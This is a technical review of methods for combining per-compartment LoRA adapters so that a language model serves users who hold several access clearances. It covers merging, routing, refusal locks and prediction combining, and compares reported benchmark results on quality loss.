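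KnOTS, the method that the paper proposes, first expresses the updates in common coordinates. It places them side by side and takes one SVD of the whole:

[ΔW₁ ΔW₂] = UΣ[V₁ᵀ V₂ᵀ].

U contains output directions that all the adapters share, Σ contains the strengths of those directions, and each Vᵢᵀ records how adapter i uses them. KnOTS applies a rule such as TIES to V₁ᵀ and V₂ᵀ, then multiplies the result by UΣ to get the merged update. In the example, U is diag(1, 1), Σ is diag(2, 1), V₁ᵀ is diag(1, 0) and V₂ᵀ is diag(0, 1). Because Σ now contains the difference in strength, the nonzero entries that the rule compares are the same size for both adapters.

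The change of coordinates does nothing for a plain average, because

UΣ × ½(V₁ᵀ + V₂ᵀ) = ½(ΔW₁ + ΔW₂).

The method can help only when the merging rule treats entries differently according to their size or sign, as TIES does. The paper reports improvements of up to 4.3% over existing rules. The merged adapter's rank can be as high as the sum of the individual adapters' ranks, so anyone who wants a small adapter still has to truncate it.

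*PGSB* (2026) proposes a newer method of this kind and criticises KnOTS for aligning only the output side. The adapters share U, but each still represents its inputs differently. The paper also objects that an SVD of the full matrices takes more computation as the model grows. An earlier method, CoreSpace, avoids both problems by working from the factors. It finds one set of directions that covers all the B matrices and another that covers all the A matrices. Two rank-16 updates to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then become two 32 by 32 matrices, with no loss of information.

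### Compressing before merging

He, Ding and colleagues use the same idea in Compress then Merge, which sets the final rank at the start. For a target rank r, it works as follows:

1. Rescale the updates so that a large adapter doesn't dominate the next step. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how much of the original difference in size remains.
2. Find r output directions U and r input directions V that together reconstruct all the rescaled updates as closely as possible.
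3. Express each original update in these directions as a small r by r matrix, Oᵢ = UᵀΔWᵢV.
4. Merge the small matrices with an ordinary rule such as TIES.
5. Convert the result back to full size as UO_mergedVᵀ, which can't have a rank above r.

At rank 16, each adapter has been reduced to 256 numbers per weight matrix before the merging rule is applied. Finding the directions for LLaMA3-8B took 691 seconds on the full matrices and 21 seconds with CoreSpace, and the merged adapters had the same accuracy. On six tasks that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best merged adapter kept 95.6% of the separate adapters' accuracy, compared with 93.1% for the best method that truncated after merging.

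These six tasks are closely related, so their adapters probably share many directions. In the two-by-two example, the updates share no directions, and Compress then Merge does no better than truncation. Suppose the target rank is 1 and step 1 rescales both updates to equal strength. A single pair of directions can capture one update completely and miss the other. A pair halfway between them captures only a quarter of each update's sum of squares. The best reconstruction therefore still erases one compartment's update, and rescaling only makes it equally good to erase either one. He, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that any method with a fixed rank must lose information when tasks are highly orthogonal, meaning they use separate directions.

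The laboratory has little reason to accept this loss, because its researcher's two adapters take up 168 megabytes when concatenated. The server can store each compartment's adapter once and join the factors when someone logs in. A fixed rank makes more sense for people with many clearances, or for a busy server, where adapters of different ranks can slow one another down. Concatenation guarantees only that the sum is exact, and a model may still answer badly with both updates at full strength.

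### Merging locks instead of knowledge

Merged adapters can also take abilities away. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes such a system for companies that want to sell individual features of a chatbot, such as maths or coding. The base model has every feature. Each adapter is a lock that makes the model refuse one feature, and the server attaches the locks for all the features that the customer hasn't paid for.

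Unlike with knowledge adapters, a user with more clearances needs fewer locks. If the invented laboratory used locks, the researcher would need two, for reinforcement learning and inference hardware. The research agent has three clearances, so it would need only one lock. A new employee with no clearances would need all four. As with knowledge adapters, the laboratory would train one lock per compartment rather than one per combination of compartments.

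To train a lock, He, Duddu and Asokan teach the model to answer questions about the feature with a fixed refusal. For each question, they also search for the small disturbance to the model's internal activations that makes a real answer most likely, then train the adapter to refuse despite it. This makes the lock harder to bypass with clever prompts. A separate part of the training keeps answers to general questions close to those of the base model.

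Merging these locks made the model refuse almost everything, including permitted requests, and sometimes it just repeated the word "sorry". The locks had all learned to push the model towards refusal, so adding them made that push too strong. For example, two locks that each contribute diag(2, 0) add up to diag(4, 0).

Locket limits the spectral norm, the largest singular value, which measures how much a matrix can stretch any input. For each layer, it multiplies the largest spectral norm of any single lock by a factor τ of at most 1 to set the limit. If the spectral norm of the sum of the attached locks exceeds this limit, Locket scales the whole matrix down to meet it. With τ = 1, diag(4, 0) becomes diag(2, 0), which is as strong as one lock.

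He, Duddu and Asokan compared this with eight standard merging methods on DeepSeek-7B-Math, a model with about 7 billion parameters. They unlocked one of four features at a time and locked the others. The table gives results for five of the methods when either maths or general knowledge was unlocked. Without any locks, the model scores 0.40 on maths and 0.53 on general knowledge.

| Merging method | Maths, unlocked | Average of locked features | General knowledge, unlocked | Average of locked features |
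|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locket | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| SVD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TIES with SVD | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DARE with a linear merge | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| DARE with TIES | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Models merged with seven of the eight standard methods refused nearly everything. The exception, DARE with TIES, preserved the permitted feature but failed to lock the others. With Locket, locked features scored zero in every combination of up to four, on all three models in the main tests, and permitted features lost at most 7 percentage points. That largest loss was still a quarter of the original score, with Llama-3-8B falling from 0.28 to 0.21 in maths. It occurred when the locks for database queries and general knowledge were on, and He, Duddu and Asokan attribute such losses to the maths questions in the general-knowledge test. An AI laboratory's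 compartments would overlap in a similar way.

Locking more features made the results worse. With six or seven of eight features locked, the model still scored up to 0.12 on some locked subjects. With seven locked, the score on philosophy, the only permitted subject, fell from 0.49 to 0.34. The researchers chose τ separately for each combination, so a laboratory with many clearance sets would have to tune it many times. They chose it using 100 examples from each test set, so the reported scores may be slightly optimistic.

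The same limit might help when several knowledge adapters add up too strongly in a shared direction, but the Locket experiments didn't test this. It would also weaken what only one adapter contributes, because it shrinks the whole matrix. If one adapter is diag(2, 0) and another is diag(2, 1), their sum is diag(4, 1). The larger of the two adapters' spectral norms is 2, so the limit reduces the sum to roughly diag(2, 0.5), which halves the component that came only from the second adapter.

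A more basic problem with using Locket for secrets is that the locked knowledge stays in the base model, which the laboratory would have to train on all four compartments. Anyone who obtained the weights could leave the locks off. The strongest attack that He, Duddu and Asokan tried got past the locks on up to 5% of prompts, compared with 97% for a model locked with a password. That rate may be acceptable when the loss is a few maths answers that users didn't pay for, but it is much less acceptable when someone can try thousands of times to extract a reinforcement-learning recipe. A lock that fails to load may also expose the secret, whereas a knowledge adapter that fails to load only makes the answer less informed.

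## How can several adapters be used without merging them in advance?

A merged adapter fixes each compartment's weight before any query arrives. The laboratory can instead keep the adapters separate, then choose and weight them for each query. Suppose the researcher asks, "Why did last week's run become unstable after we changed the code filter?" A full answer needs both the training-data compartment, which records what the new filter removes, and the optimisers compartment, which records what makes the optimiser unstable. Whatever the design, the system should look up her clearance set and drop the reinforcement-learning and inference-hardware adapters before any ranking or scoring.

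### Retrieving one permitted adapter

The simplest design loads whichever permitted adapter looks most relevant. AdapterSwap, the 2024 system from Fleshman and colleagues, makes this choice with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The operators first use a ready-made embedding model to convert sample documents from each compartment into lists of 768 numbers. They shorten these lists with linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the compartments' documents. Then they fit a Gaussian mixture, which has one bell-shaped cloud of probability for each adapter. The system embeds and shortens each new query in the same way, then ranks the adapters by how dense their clouds are at the resulting point.

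The researcher's query mentions both a filter and an unstable run, so its point may fall between two clouds. If the optimisers cloud is slightly denser there, the system loads only that adapter. The model can then explain what usually makes the optimiser unstable, but it lacks information about what the new filter removed. With only the training-data adapter, the reverse would be true. In either case, the model may make a plausible guess about the missing information, and the researcher might not notice.

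The website experiment by Fleshman and colleagues could not measure this loss, because only one adapter was trained on each document. The table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better) on the second half of a document, given the first half.

| Model | Correct adapter | Retriever's first choice | Average of top two | Average of top three | First choice with correct adapter barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
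| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 | 28.2 |

Perplexity rose for all four models when the system barred the correct adapter, for example from 2.4 to 15.2 for Llama-2. The retriever's first choice was correct 69% to 81% of the time, but only 45% to 53% of the time when it used principal component analysis, which ignores the compartment labels. The researcher's system would have only two adapters to choose from instead of 21, but their subjects would probably be harder to tell apart.

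The top two adapters included the correct one 82% to 88% of the time. Yet for three of the four models, averaging them did worse than barring the correct adapter and using the best one left. The test rewards close recall of particular documents, and an adapter at half strength may lose much of that recall. Fleshman and colleagues conclude that a single adapter is probably best when it holds all the information, while mixtures may suit other queries.

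They also report that adapters can be mixed only if they start training from the same random seed. This would make sense if the software averages the A and B matrices separately. Adapters that start with the same A may end up with similar ones, and if A₁ = A₂, averaging separately gives the correct result despite the cross terms. Using one seed for every compartment takes no extra work, so the laboratory should do it even if it has no plans to mix adapters.

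### Selecting one adapter with a key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy propose key-gated routing, which also activates exactly one adapter per request but selects it using a secret token at the start of the prompt, regardless of the query's subject. Their system, LOCKET, is unrelated to the feature-locking system of the same name.

The server runs the prompt through the base model, and a small network then reads the model's internal state at the position of the secret token and selects an adapter. The server then removes the token and generates the answer with that adapter in a second pass. The state at each position in the base model depends only on that position and earlier ones, so nothing a user types after the token can change the selection. In tests with two adapters, the network always selected the correct one, and the extra pass added less than 4% to the response time.

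One key therefore gives the researcher half of what she needs for her query. She could ask twice with different keys, or the laboratory could train a union adapter and give it its own key. If the server already knows who she is, it could make the same choice with an ordinary table of users and adapters instead of a trained network.

### Mixing several adapters by similarity

*AC-LoRA*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, can use both of the researcher's adapters for one query. It compares the query with stored embeddings of each adapter's training documents and uses the similarity scores as mixing weights, so it doesn't need a trained router.

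A summary of *AC-LoRA* on the website Paper Notes gives the steps in more detail:

1. Remove every stored document that the user may not see.
2. Find the remaining documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.
3. Average the similarity scores of documents that belong to the same adapter.
4. Discard any adapter whose average is below a threshold.
5. Convert the remaining scores into weights that add up to 1, and use them to combine the adapters' outputs inside the model.

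The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Step 5 uses the softmax function. With scores s₁ and s₂, the first adapter's weight is

w₁ = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂).

If the researcher's query scores 0.8 for training data and 0.6 for optimisers, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, which is almost an equal average. Even scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.69 and 0.31. If the scores lie between 0 and 1 and the software doesn't rescale them first, neither of two adapters can get a weight above 0.73, so an irrelevant one would keep more than a quarter of the total weight unless the threshold removed it. The summary reports that quality fell without the threshold and that similarity weights worked much better than equal ones, but it gives no figures for either comparison.

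According to *AC-LoRA*, its system matches or exceeds leading methods for mixing LoRA adapters on two datasets. A comparison with the correct single adapter or with a union adapter would be more useful to the researcher, because the AdapterSwap results show that one mixture can beat another while both recall much less than a single adapter does.

The system can also tell users when a compartment they can't enter has more relevant material. This may help users who need to request access, but it makes the response depend on a forbidden compartment, which, strictly speaking, fails the isolation test.

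### Weighting adapters by their response to the query

The server can also measure relevance by how strongly each adapter reacts to a query, without storing any documents. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, built a system called LoGo that does this. It attaches all available adapters and runs the query through the model once. In the last layer, it takes the model's internal state h at the final token of the query and computes each adapter's contribution, ΔWᵢh. The length of this vector is the adapter's score:

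sᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢh‖.

LoGo keeps the adapters with the highest scores, divides each score by their total to get the weights, and uses these weights for the whole answer. A variant uses entropy to score adapters by how concentrated their contribution is on a few entries. This variant was less reliable with DeepSeek-LLM-7B, averaging 21.9 on a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 23.7 for the base model alone.

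The two small adapters from the merging example show how the weights depend on the query. The training-data update is diag(2, 0) and the optimisers update is diag(0, 1). For h = (1, 1), their contributions are (2, 0) and (0, 1), with lengths 2 and 1, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For h = (0.5, 2), the lengths are 1 and 2, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3.

The first case also shows a bias towards adapters with large updates. The training-data adapter's contribution is twice as long as the other's and gets twice the weight, so its weighted contribution is four times as long (1.33 against 0.33). An adapter whose update is ten times as large as another's would have a hundred times the influence on an input that suits both equally. Lee and colleagues checked for a similar bias towards adapters with higher rank, and found that the choice depended mainly on the training dataset. They also found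 that LoGo selected under-trained adapters less often, which they count as an advantage. But the adapter for a compartment with few documents might also have a small update because it had little training, and LoGo could give it too little weight even when the compartment holds the answer. The laboratory can reduce this risk by rescaling the updates to similar sizes beforehand.

The tests used 260 adapters, each trained on a different language task, and LoGo mixed the 20 with the highest scores. The table compares LoGo with other ways of choosing and weighting adapters for Llama-3.1-8B. Higher values are better, but each row has its own scale.

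| Task group | Base model | One adapter | 20, equal weights | 20, by document similarity | 20, LoGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning puzzles | 27.3 | 43.3 | 33.9 | 43.7 | 38.3 |
| Translation | 24.5 | 23.3 | 25.1 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Turning data into text | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.4 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
| Questions answered from memory | 40.4 | 40.2 | 42.6 | 43.7 | 44.0 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 34.0 | 35.8 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 35.9 |

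On the reasoning puzzles, a single adapter scored 43.3 and LoGo scored 38.3, although Lee and colleagues say that mixing consistently beats a single adapter. A method based on similarity to stored documents, the kind of signal AC-LoRA uses, scored higher than LoGo on two groups, the same on one and slightly lower on the other two. So LoGo's main advantage is that it needs no index of documents, where secrets would also have to be protected.

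These results look much better for mixing than AdapterSwap's, perhaps because the tasks differ. Adapters for related tasks can all help with the form of an answer, and Lee and colleagues say that such adapters mainly change high-level behaviour. The researcher needs particular facts, which perhaps only one adapter has learned. Lee and colleagues' test of mismatched subjects is closer to her situation. On medical exam questions, the base model scored 0.5%, a medical adapter 63.1%, and adapters for maths and creative writing 0.5% and 0.6%. Much of the medical adapter's gain may come from learning the expected answer format, since guessing on a multiple-choice exam should score well above 0.5%.

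Lee and colleagues also looked for direct signs of interference and found that about 16% of pairs among the selected adapters made contributions with a negative cosine, meaning that they pointed in partly opposing directions. They conclude that destructive interference is not a dominant effect. The figure supports this for their adapters, because independent random directions would oppose each other about half the time. But it doesn't distinguish slight opposition from severe, and it misses cases where two adapters push too far in the same direction, as the merged refusal locks did. Lee and colleagues' adapters were also chosen from 260 because they all responded strongly to the same query, so the laboratory would have to measure the researcher's pair on questions about her compartments.

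### Changing the weights within an answer

The researcher's answer might first describe what the filter removed, then explain how this affected the optimiser. The training-data adapter matters most at the start and the optimisers adapter later, but LoGo would use the same weights throughout. Earlier systems addressed this with a gate, a small trained network that sets the weights. According to Lee and colleagues, LoRA-Flow (2024) trains a router that computes new weights for every token. Other systems from around that time, such as LoRAHub, learned one fixed set of weights per task from labelled examples.

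Trained gates have the same counting problem as union adapters. A gate for the researcher has to learn when to give more weight to each of her compartments, which takes examples from both. The research agent would need a different gate. If the laboratory trained one gate on examples from all four compartments and gave it to everyone, the gate's weights would depend on data that some users may not see. Fleshman and colleagues make a related objection to AdapterFusion, which combines adapters using a trained attention mechanism. Because the mechanism depends on the adapters it was trained with, it is difficult to delete one compartment's data cleanly.

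Fleshman's later work, *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG)* (2025), avoids training a gate. It selects adapters separately for each token and layer, using no additional data, and reports better results than earlier data-free methods on tasks that depend on knowledge. The model could then use both of the researcher's adapters in one answer without blending them at every step. Another approach is to train the adapters from the start to work in any permitted combination, as modular expert models do.

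### Combining the predictions of separate models

The designs described so far combine adapters inside the model. The server can also run two complete models, one with each adapter, and combine only their predictions for the next token. The rule for combining them determines whether knowledge that only one adapter has is preserved in the combined prediction.

Suppose the answer so far reads "The new filter removes", and there are four possible next words. The model with the training-data adapter has learned the correct word and gives it a probability of 0.7, and each of the others 0.1. The model with the optimisers adapter has not learned it, and gives it 0.1 and each of the others 0.3. A plain average gives the correct word 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, so the correct word is still the most likely.

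Averaging the predictions also limits how much one adapter can worsen another's results. The average of two probabilities is at least half of either one, so the combined perplexity over a whole document is at most twice that of the better model, or n times with n models. If the correct adapter has a perplexity of 1.4, as it did for Mistral, averaging its predictions with any other adapter's gives at most 2.8. Averaging the top two adapters themselves, instead of their predictions, gave a perplexity of 34.8, although the correct adapter was missing from the pair in 12% of cases.

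*DOMBA* uses the opposite rule, suppressing anything that only one model has learned. It first divides each model's probabilities by their geometric mean, which shows how likely each word is compared with a typical one. In the example, the first model's values are 4.30 for the correct word and 0.61 for each wrong word, and the second model's are 0.44 and 1.32. DOMBA then takes the smaller value for each word, 0.44 for the correct word and 0.61 for each wrong one, and rescales these values to add up to 1. This gives the correct word a probability of 0.19 and each wrong word 0.27.

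This would be a bad way to combine the researcher's adapters, because each is useful for what the other lacks. DOMBA, however, uses it to suppress secrets. The organisation divides all its compartments into two groups and trains one model on each group. Both models learn the organisation's general style and vocabulary, but only one learns any given secret, so taking the smaller value keeps the common material and suppresses the secrets. Before serving someone cleared for a particular compartment, the organisation also trains the other group's model on that compartment, so that the rule no longer suppresses its contents.

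The experiments used OpenAI's original GPT model, with 117 million parameters, and treated ten kinds of recipe and 50 films as compartments. The table gives perplexities for a single model trained on everything and for two ways of combining the same two half-trained models. Distinctive phrases are ingredients or cast members' names that mostly belong to one compartment.

| Text | One model trained on everything | Two models, arithmetic mean | Two models, smaller value |
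|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, whole text | 15.6 | 17.8 | 21.1 |
| Recipes, distinctive phrases | 15.3 | 19.8 | 62.0 |
| Film reviews, whole text | 41.6 | 43.6 | 49.8 |
| Film reviews, distinctive phrases | 61.8 | 78.9 | 1,161 |

*DOMBA* treats averaging the two models' predictions as the insecure option because it reveals secrets from either model, but this is what someone cleared for everything in both models needs. The average performed close to the fully trained model on whole text. It fell further behind on distinctive phrases, though far less than the minimum did. This suggests that averaging predictions could work for two clearances, but the test used a very small model from 2018 and had it predict reviews and recipes, not answer questions.

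DOMBA could serve the researcher if both models had learned both of her compartments, but this would require extra training for her clearance set. The paper suggests but does not test a mixture of experts for users with several access rights. DOMBA requires compartments that share secrets to go in the same group. At an AI laboratory, the optimiser compartment may share details with the training data compartment, which may in turn share details with the reinforcement learning compartment. A chain of such overlaps could put every compartment in one group and leave the other empty. Even if the compartments divide cleanly, DOMBA relies on a mathematical limit on how much a secret's probability can rise, whereas leaving an adapter out removes its contents entirely.

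### What more active adapters cost

Adapters are small, so mixing them inside the model takes little extra memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, the research agent's three rank-16 adapters take up 252 megabytes and add about 1.6% to the multiplications for each token. Combining predictions takes much more computation and memory, because each adapter needs its own full pass through the base model and its own cache of the intermediate results for earlier tokens. This cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each of the 32 layers, or about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per number. A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore needs about 1.05 gigabytes for each adapter.

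| Design for the research agent | Active adapters | Multiplications per token, relative to the base model | Cache for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve one adapter | 84 MB | 1.005 | 1.05 GB |
| Mix three inside the model | 252 MB | 1.016 | 1.05 GB |
| Combine predictions from three | 252 MB | 3.016 | 3.15 GB |

The three models in the last row can share one copy of the base weights, and the server can run them in one batch, as it would requests from three different users. The response may then take less than three times as long on a quiet server, but a busy server would handle fewer users. *DOMBA* needs two models for every request, however many compartments there are.

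Mixing inside the model can also be slower than expected from the number of multiplications. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, a pass took 0.06 seconds without adapters, and each adapter added about 0.005 seconds, or 8%, despite having less than 0.1% of the model's parameters. This is probably because ordinary software starts several small operations for each adapter in each layer, and GPUs handle many small operations inefficiently. At this rate, scoring all 260 adapters takes about 1.3 seconds, while scoring the researcher's two would take 0.01 seconds. On the reasoning puzzles, LoGo took about 2 seconds per question, compared with 0.47 seconds for the base model and roughly 2 seconds for two other systems that mixed 20 adapters. Longer answers spread the scoring time over more tokens, and LoGo's time per token levelled off after about 100 tokens.

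A server could avoid most of the small operations by joining the researcher's two rank-16 adapters into one rank-32 adapter. For an input x, it would compute A₁x and A₂x together as 32 numbers, multiply the first 16 by w₁ and the last 16 by w₂, and then apply [B₁ B₂]. This gives exactly w₁B₁A₁x + w₂B₂A₂x, even if the weights change with every token, so speed is a weak reason to prefer fixed weights when someone holds only a few clearances.

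## How much quality is lost as compartments are added, and why?

Merging and joint activation both combine adapters that were not trained to work together. The most direct measurements of the resulting loss in quality come from Jayaraman and colleagues, who simulated users with two or more clearances and compared three ways of serving them. With two clearances, merging and joint activation achieved between an eighth and a third of what a union adapter did on three of four datasets with Llama-3.1-8B. The causes of the loss are less clear.

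### How the experiment worked

Jayaraman and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They divided each of the five datasets below by subject and treated each subject as a compartment.

| Dataset | Content | Compartments | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons | 3 | 2,936 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 3 | 360 |
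| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 4,089 |
| RCV1 | Reuters news articles | 4 | 45,622 |
| PubMedQA | Medical articles with questions and answers | 10 | 200,000 |

Their names for the three methods are Activate (joint activation, which averages the adapters' activations), Merge (the SVD method) and Union (a union adapter).

The main measure of quality is the Utility Gap Index. Let S_u and S_v be two clearance sets with no compartment in common, and let U be a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers. The auditor asks questions drawn from the data of S_u, first with the adapters for S_u active and then with those for S_v:

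gap(S_u, S_v) = |U(S_u active) − U(S_v active)|.

The UGI is the average gap over all such pairs, counting each pair in both orders. Suppose the auditor asks 100 questions about training data and optimisers. The model answers 60 correctly with the researcher's adapters and 5 with those of a colleague cleared for the other two compartments, so the gap is 0.55.

A model can have excellent quality and a UGI of zero. Jayaraman and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the compartments and gave it an instruction such as "use domain 1" with each query. It learned about as well as an ordinary adapter, but it answered questions from every compartment regardless of the instruction, so its UGI was close to zero.

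With separate adapters, the UGI is a better guide to quality, as long as the wrong adapter scores close to zero. This condition holds for SimpleQA, where the single adapters answered 55% of their training questions correctly and the gap was about 0.50, so the wrong adapter must have scored about 5%. Any large fall in the gap must therefore come from worse answers for the permitted user. The condition holds less well for WMDP, where a guess is often right.

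### The loss with two compartments

The table gives the gap in verbatim accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. WMDP and GPQA have three compartments each, so any two users with two clearances share at least one. For these datasets, the researchers scored only the data that the two users did not share.

| Dataset | Llama: Activate | Llama: Merge | Llama: Union | Mistral: Activate | Mistral: Merge | Mistral: Union |
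|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| GPQA | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| SimpleQA | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| RCV1 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.26 |

Union adapters had the largest gap in every row. On SimpleQA with Llama, merging kept 31% of the union gap and joint activation kept 34%. On GPQA, they kept 16% and 29%. Both methods kept more on WMDP, at 62% and 79%, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer is a single token, whereas a SimpleQA answer may need several correct tokens in a row.

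The union adapters for SimpleQA seem to have lost no quality compared with single adapters. Their gap is 0.59, larger than the roughly 0.50 for users with one clearance. Pooling two compartments doubles the number of training steps for the same number of passes through the data, which may explain the larger gap.

The loss looks worse under verbatim accuracy than under a more lenient score, because one wrong word makes a nearly correct answer count as wrong. With BLEURT, a trained model that scores how close two texts are in meaning, the SimpleQA gaps were 0.16 for joint activation, 0.12 for merging and 0.32 for union adapters. Joint activation therefore kept half of the union gap, compared with a third under verbatim accuracy. The RCV1 gaps were 0.11, 0.07 and 0.22 in the same order, so the combined adapters had retained something about the articles even though they rarely reproduced an answer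 exactly. Whether a partly correct answer is useful depends on the question. The researcher could work with a rough account of what the new code filter removes, but a rough value for a learning rate could ruin a training run.

PubMedQA had gaps of 0.01 or less for all three mechanisms. Jayaraman and colleagues attribute this to their use of a clustering algorithm to group similar articles into compartments, which leaves the same kind of text in every compartment. The adapters had also memorised very little of the 200,000 articles. Their word-sequence overlap with the correct answers was 0.10 on training articles and 0.09 on new ones. The single adapters held so little compartment-specific knowledge that combining them could lose almost none. An AI laboratory could get a similarly misleading small gap if it trained a small adapter on a very large archive and tested the merge without first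 testing the adapter.

### More than two compartments

Jayaraman and colleagues tested larger sets of compartments on SimpleQA because its ten subjects allow two users to hold up to five clearances each without sharing any. With two compartments, joint activation performed slightly better than merging, but with more it collapsed, while merging declined more gradually. Union adapters kept their gap even with more than four compartments. The pattern was similar for both base models.

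The laboratory's research agent has three clearances, which puts it in the range where joint activation failed. Merging would work better for it, but merging lost about two thirds of the union gap with only two SimpleQA compartments.

These experiments don't show how much the loss in quality depends on the compartments' subjects. SimpleQA's categories include music, geography and sport, which have little in common, whereas two compartments at an AI laboratory might use the same vocabulary and describe the same training runs. This overlap could reduce the loss, because the adapters might learn similar ways of answering, or increase it, because each adapter would respond more strongly to questions meant for the other.

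### The questions came from the training data

The accuracy figures show that most of these gaps measure recall of questions the adapters saw in training, since a gap between two accuracies can't be larger than the higher one. On SimpleQA, the union gap was 0.59, but no fully trained or LoRA-trained Llama model averaged above 0.20 on held-out questions. The corresponding figures are 0.31 and 0.05 for GPQA, and 0.24 and 0.18 for RCV1. Only the WMDP gap of 0.34 could have come from held-out questions, where average accuracy reached 0.60.

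Testing on the training questions is less of a flaw here than it would be in a test of reasoning. A held-out SimpleQA question usually asks about a fact that appears nowhere in the training set, so the adapter could not have learned it. A compartment adapter has to retain what its documents contain, and the experiment shows how much it still retains after being combined with others. But the researcher won't phrase her questions exactly as the training examples do. A more realistic test would use new questions about the same documents, which neither the training set nor the held-out set includes.

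Training a separate adapter for each compartment also lowers accuracy on held-out questions, even before adapters are merged. One adapter trained on all ten SimpleQA compartments answered 17% of the new questions correctly, while the single-compartment adapters averaged 2%. For WMDP the figures were 60% and 49%. Jayaraman and colleagues note that each SimpleQA adapter saw only a fraction of an already small dataset, and they expect separate adapters to improve with more data. An adapter has to learn how to answer a kind of question, and a small compartment gives it few examples to learn from. The researcher would therefore lose some quality even if merging two adapters were perfect.

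### General ability can survive when compartment knowledge doesn't

Much of the literature on merging reports smaller losses because it measures something else. For example, Aharon and colleagues tested how well Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its original abilities in their four-adapter merges. They used GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems) and HumanEval (164 programming problems).

| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
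|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Sum at full strength | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| Sum at half strength | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |
| MagMax | 0.685 | 0.524 | 0.168 |

MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight and discards the others. On GSM8K, TIES and the half-strength sum were within the margin of error of the base model. On HumanEval, the best merge lost 6.7 percentage points, but the margin of error is several points with so few problems. Including the adapter trained for the wrong version of Llama increased the full-strength sum's loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points.

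Avoiding such damage is different from keeping what the adapters learned. When Aharon and colleagues tested the four adapters individually, only the maths adapter showed a clear benefit on any test, a gain of one percentage point on MATH-500. The half-strength merge scored 1.6 points above the base model on MATH-500, but the margin of error was about as large, so the result is little evidence of whether merging preserves what adapters learned.

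Their search for better weights shows how far the two aims can diverge. The best weight they found for the maths adapter when trying to preserve GSM8K was −0.5, which means subtracting half of the adapter from the model. This raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the small set of problems used for the search. On the full tests, it beat the full-strength sum but not TIES or the half-strength sum, and it lost some of what the maths adapter had added. A laboratory that chose its merging weights using only general tests could likewise find that removing a compartment adapter gave the best scores. It also needs test questions about each compartment. Those questions are secret, so only someone cleared for the compartment can write them or mark the answers.

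### Dilution

Averaging two adapters halves the strength of each, and averaging three cuts it to a third. This alone could cause a large loss of quality, even if the adapters didn't interfere with each other.

A simplified calculation shows why. Language models give each possible next word a score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. With only two possible words, the probability of the correct one is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its score minus the other's. Suppose the base model scores the wrong word 4 points higher, and the adapter at full strength shifts d by 8 points in favour of the correct one. Then d is 4 at full strength, 0 at half strength and −1.33 at a third. If an answer consists of five such words, the chance of getting all of them right falls from about 91% at full strength to 3% at half strength and 0.04% at a third.

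| Adapter strength | Probability of each correct word | Probability of a correct five-word answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 98% | 91% |
| Half | 50% | 3% |
| One third | 21% | 0.04% |

Real models don't respond to an adapter's strength this regularly, but the calculation fits two results. Joint activation, which averages the updates, got much worse with more than two compartments, and quality fell least on WMDP, where the answer is one token long. If the merge added the updates instead, it avoided dilution, which would explain its slower decline.

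Raising the strength would reduce dilution, but the GSM8K and HumanEval results show that it can damage general ability. No setting is certain to avoid both problems.

A laboratory can measure dilution by running the training-data adapter alone at half strength and asking the same questions as before. If recall falls as far as it does when two adapters are averaged, dilution explains the loss. If recall is still good, the second adapter must be causing the loss. Jayaraman and colleagues' results do not separate these two causes.

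### Lost rank

Merging may also lose knowledge when it truncates the result to a smaller rank, but comparing Activate with Merge suggests that truncation caused little of the loss with two compartments. Activate keeps both adapters at full rank, yet on SimpleQA with Llama it fell 0.39 short of the union adapter, compared with 0.41 for Merge. On GPQA, the shortfalls were 0.22 for Activate and 0.26 for Merge. If both methods used the same scale, truncation can explain only the differences of 0.02 and 0.04.

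Rank 64 was also large enough to hold the knowledge. Jayaraman and colleagues gave all their adapters the same rank, so the union adapter held two compartments in a matrix no larger than a single-compartment adapter's, and it kept its gap with five compartments. An update of this size can evidently serve both compartments well, but combining two separately trained adapters doesn't produce it.

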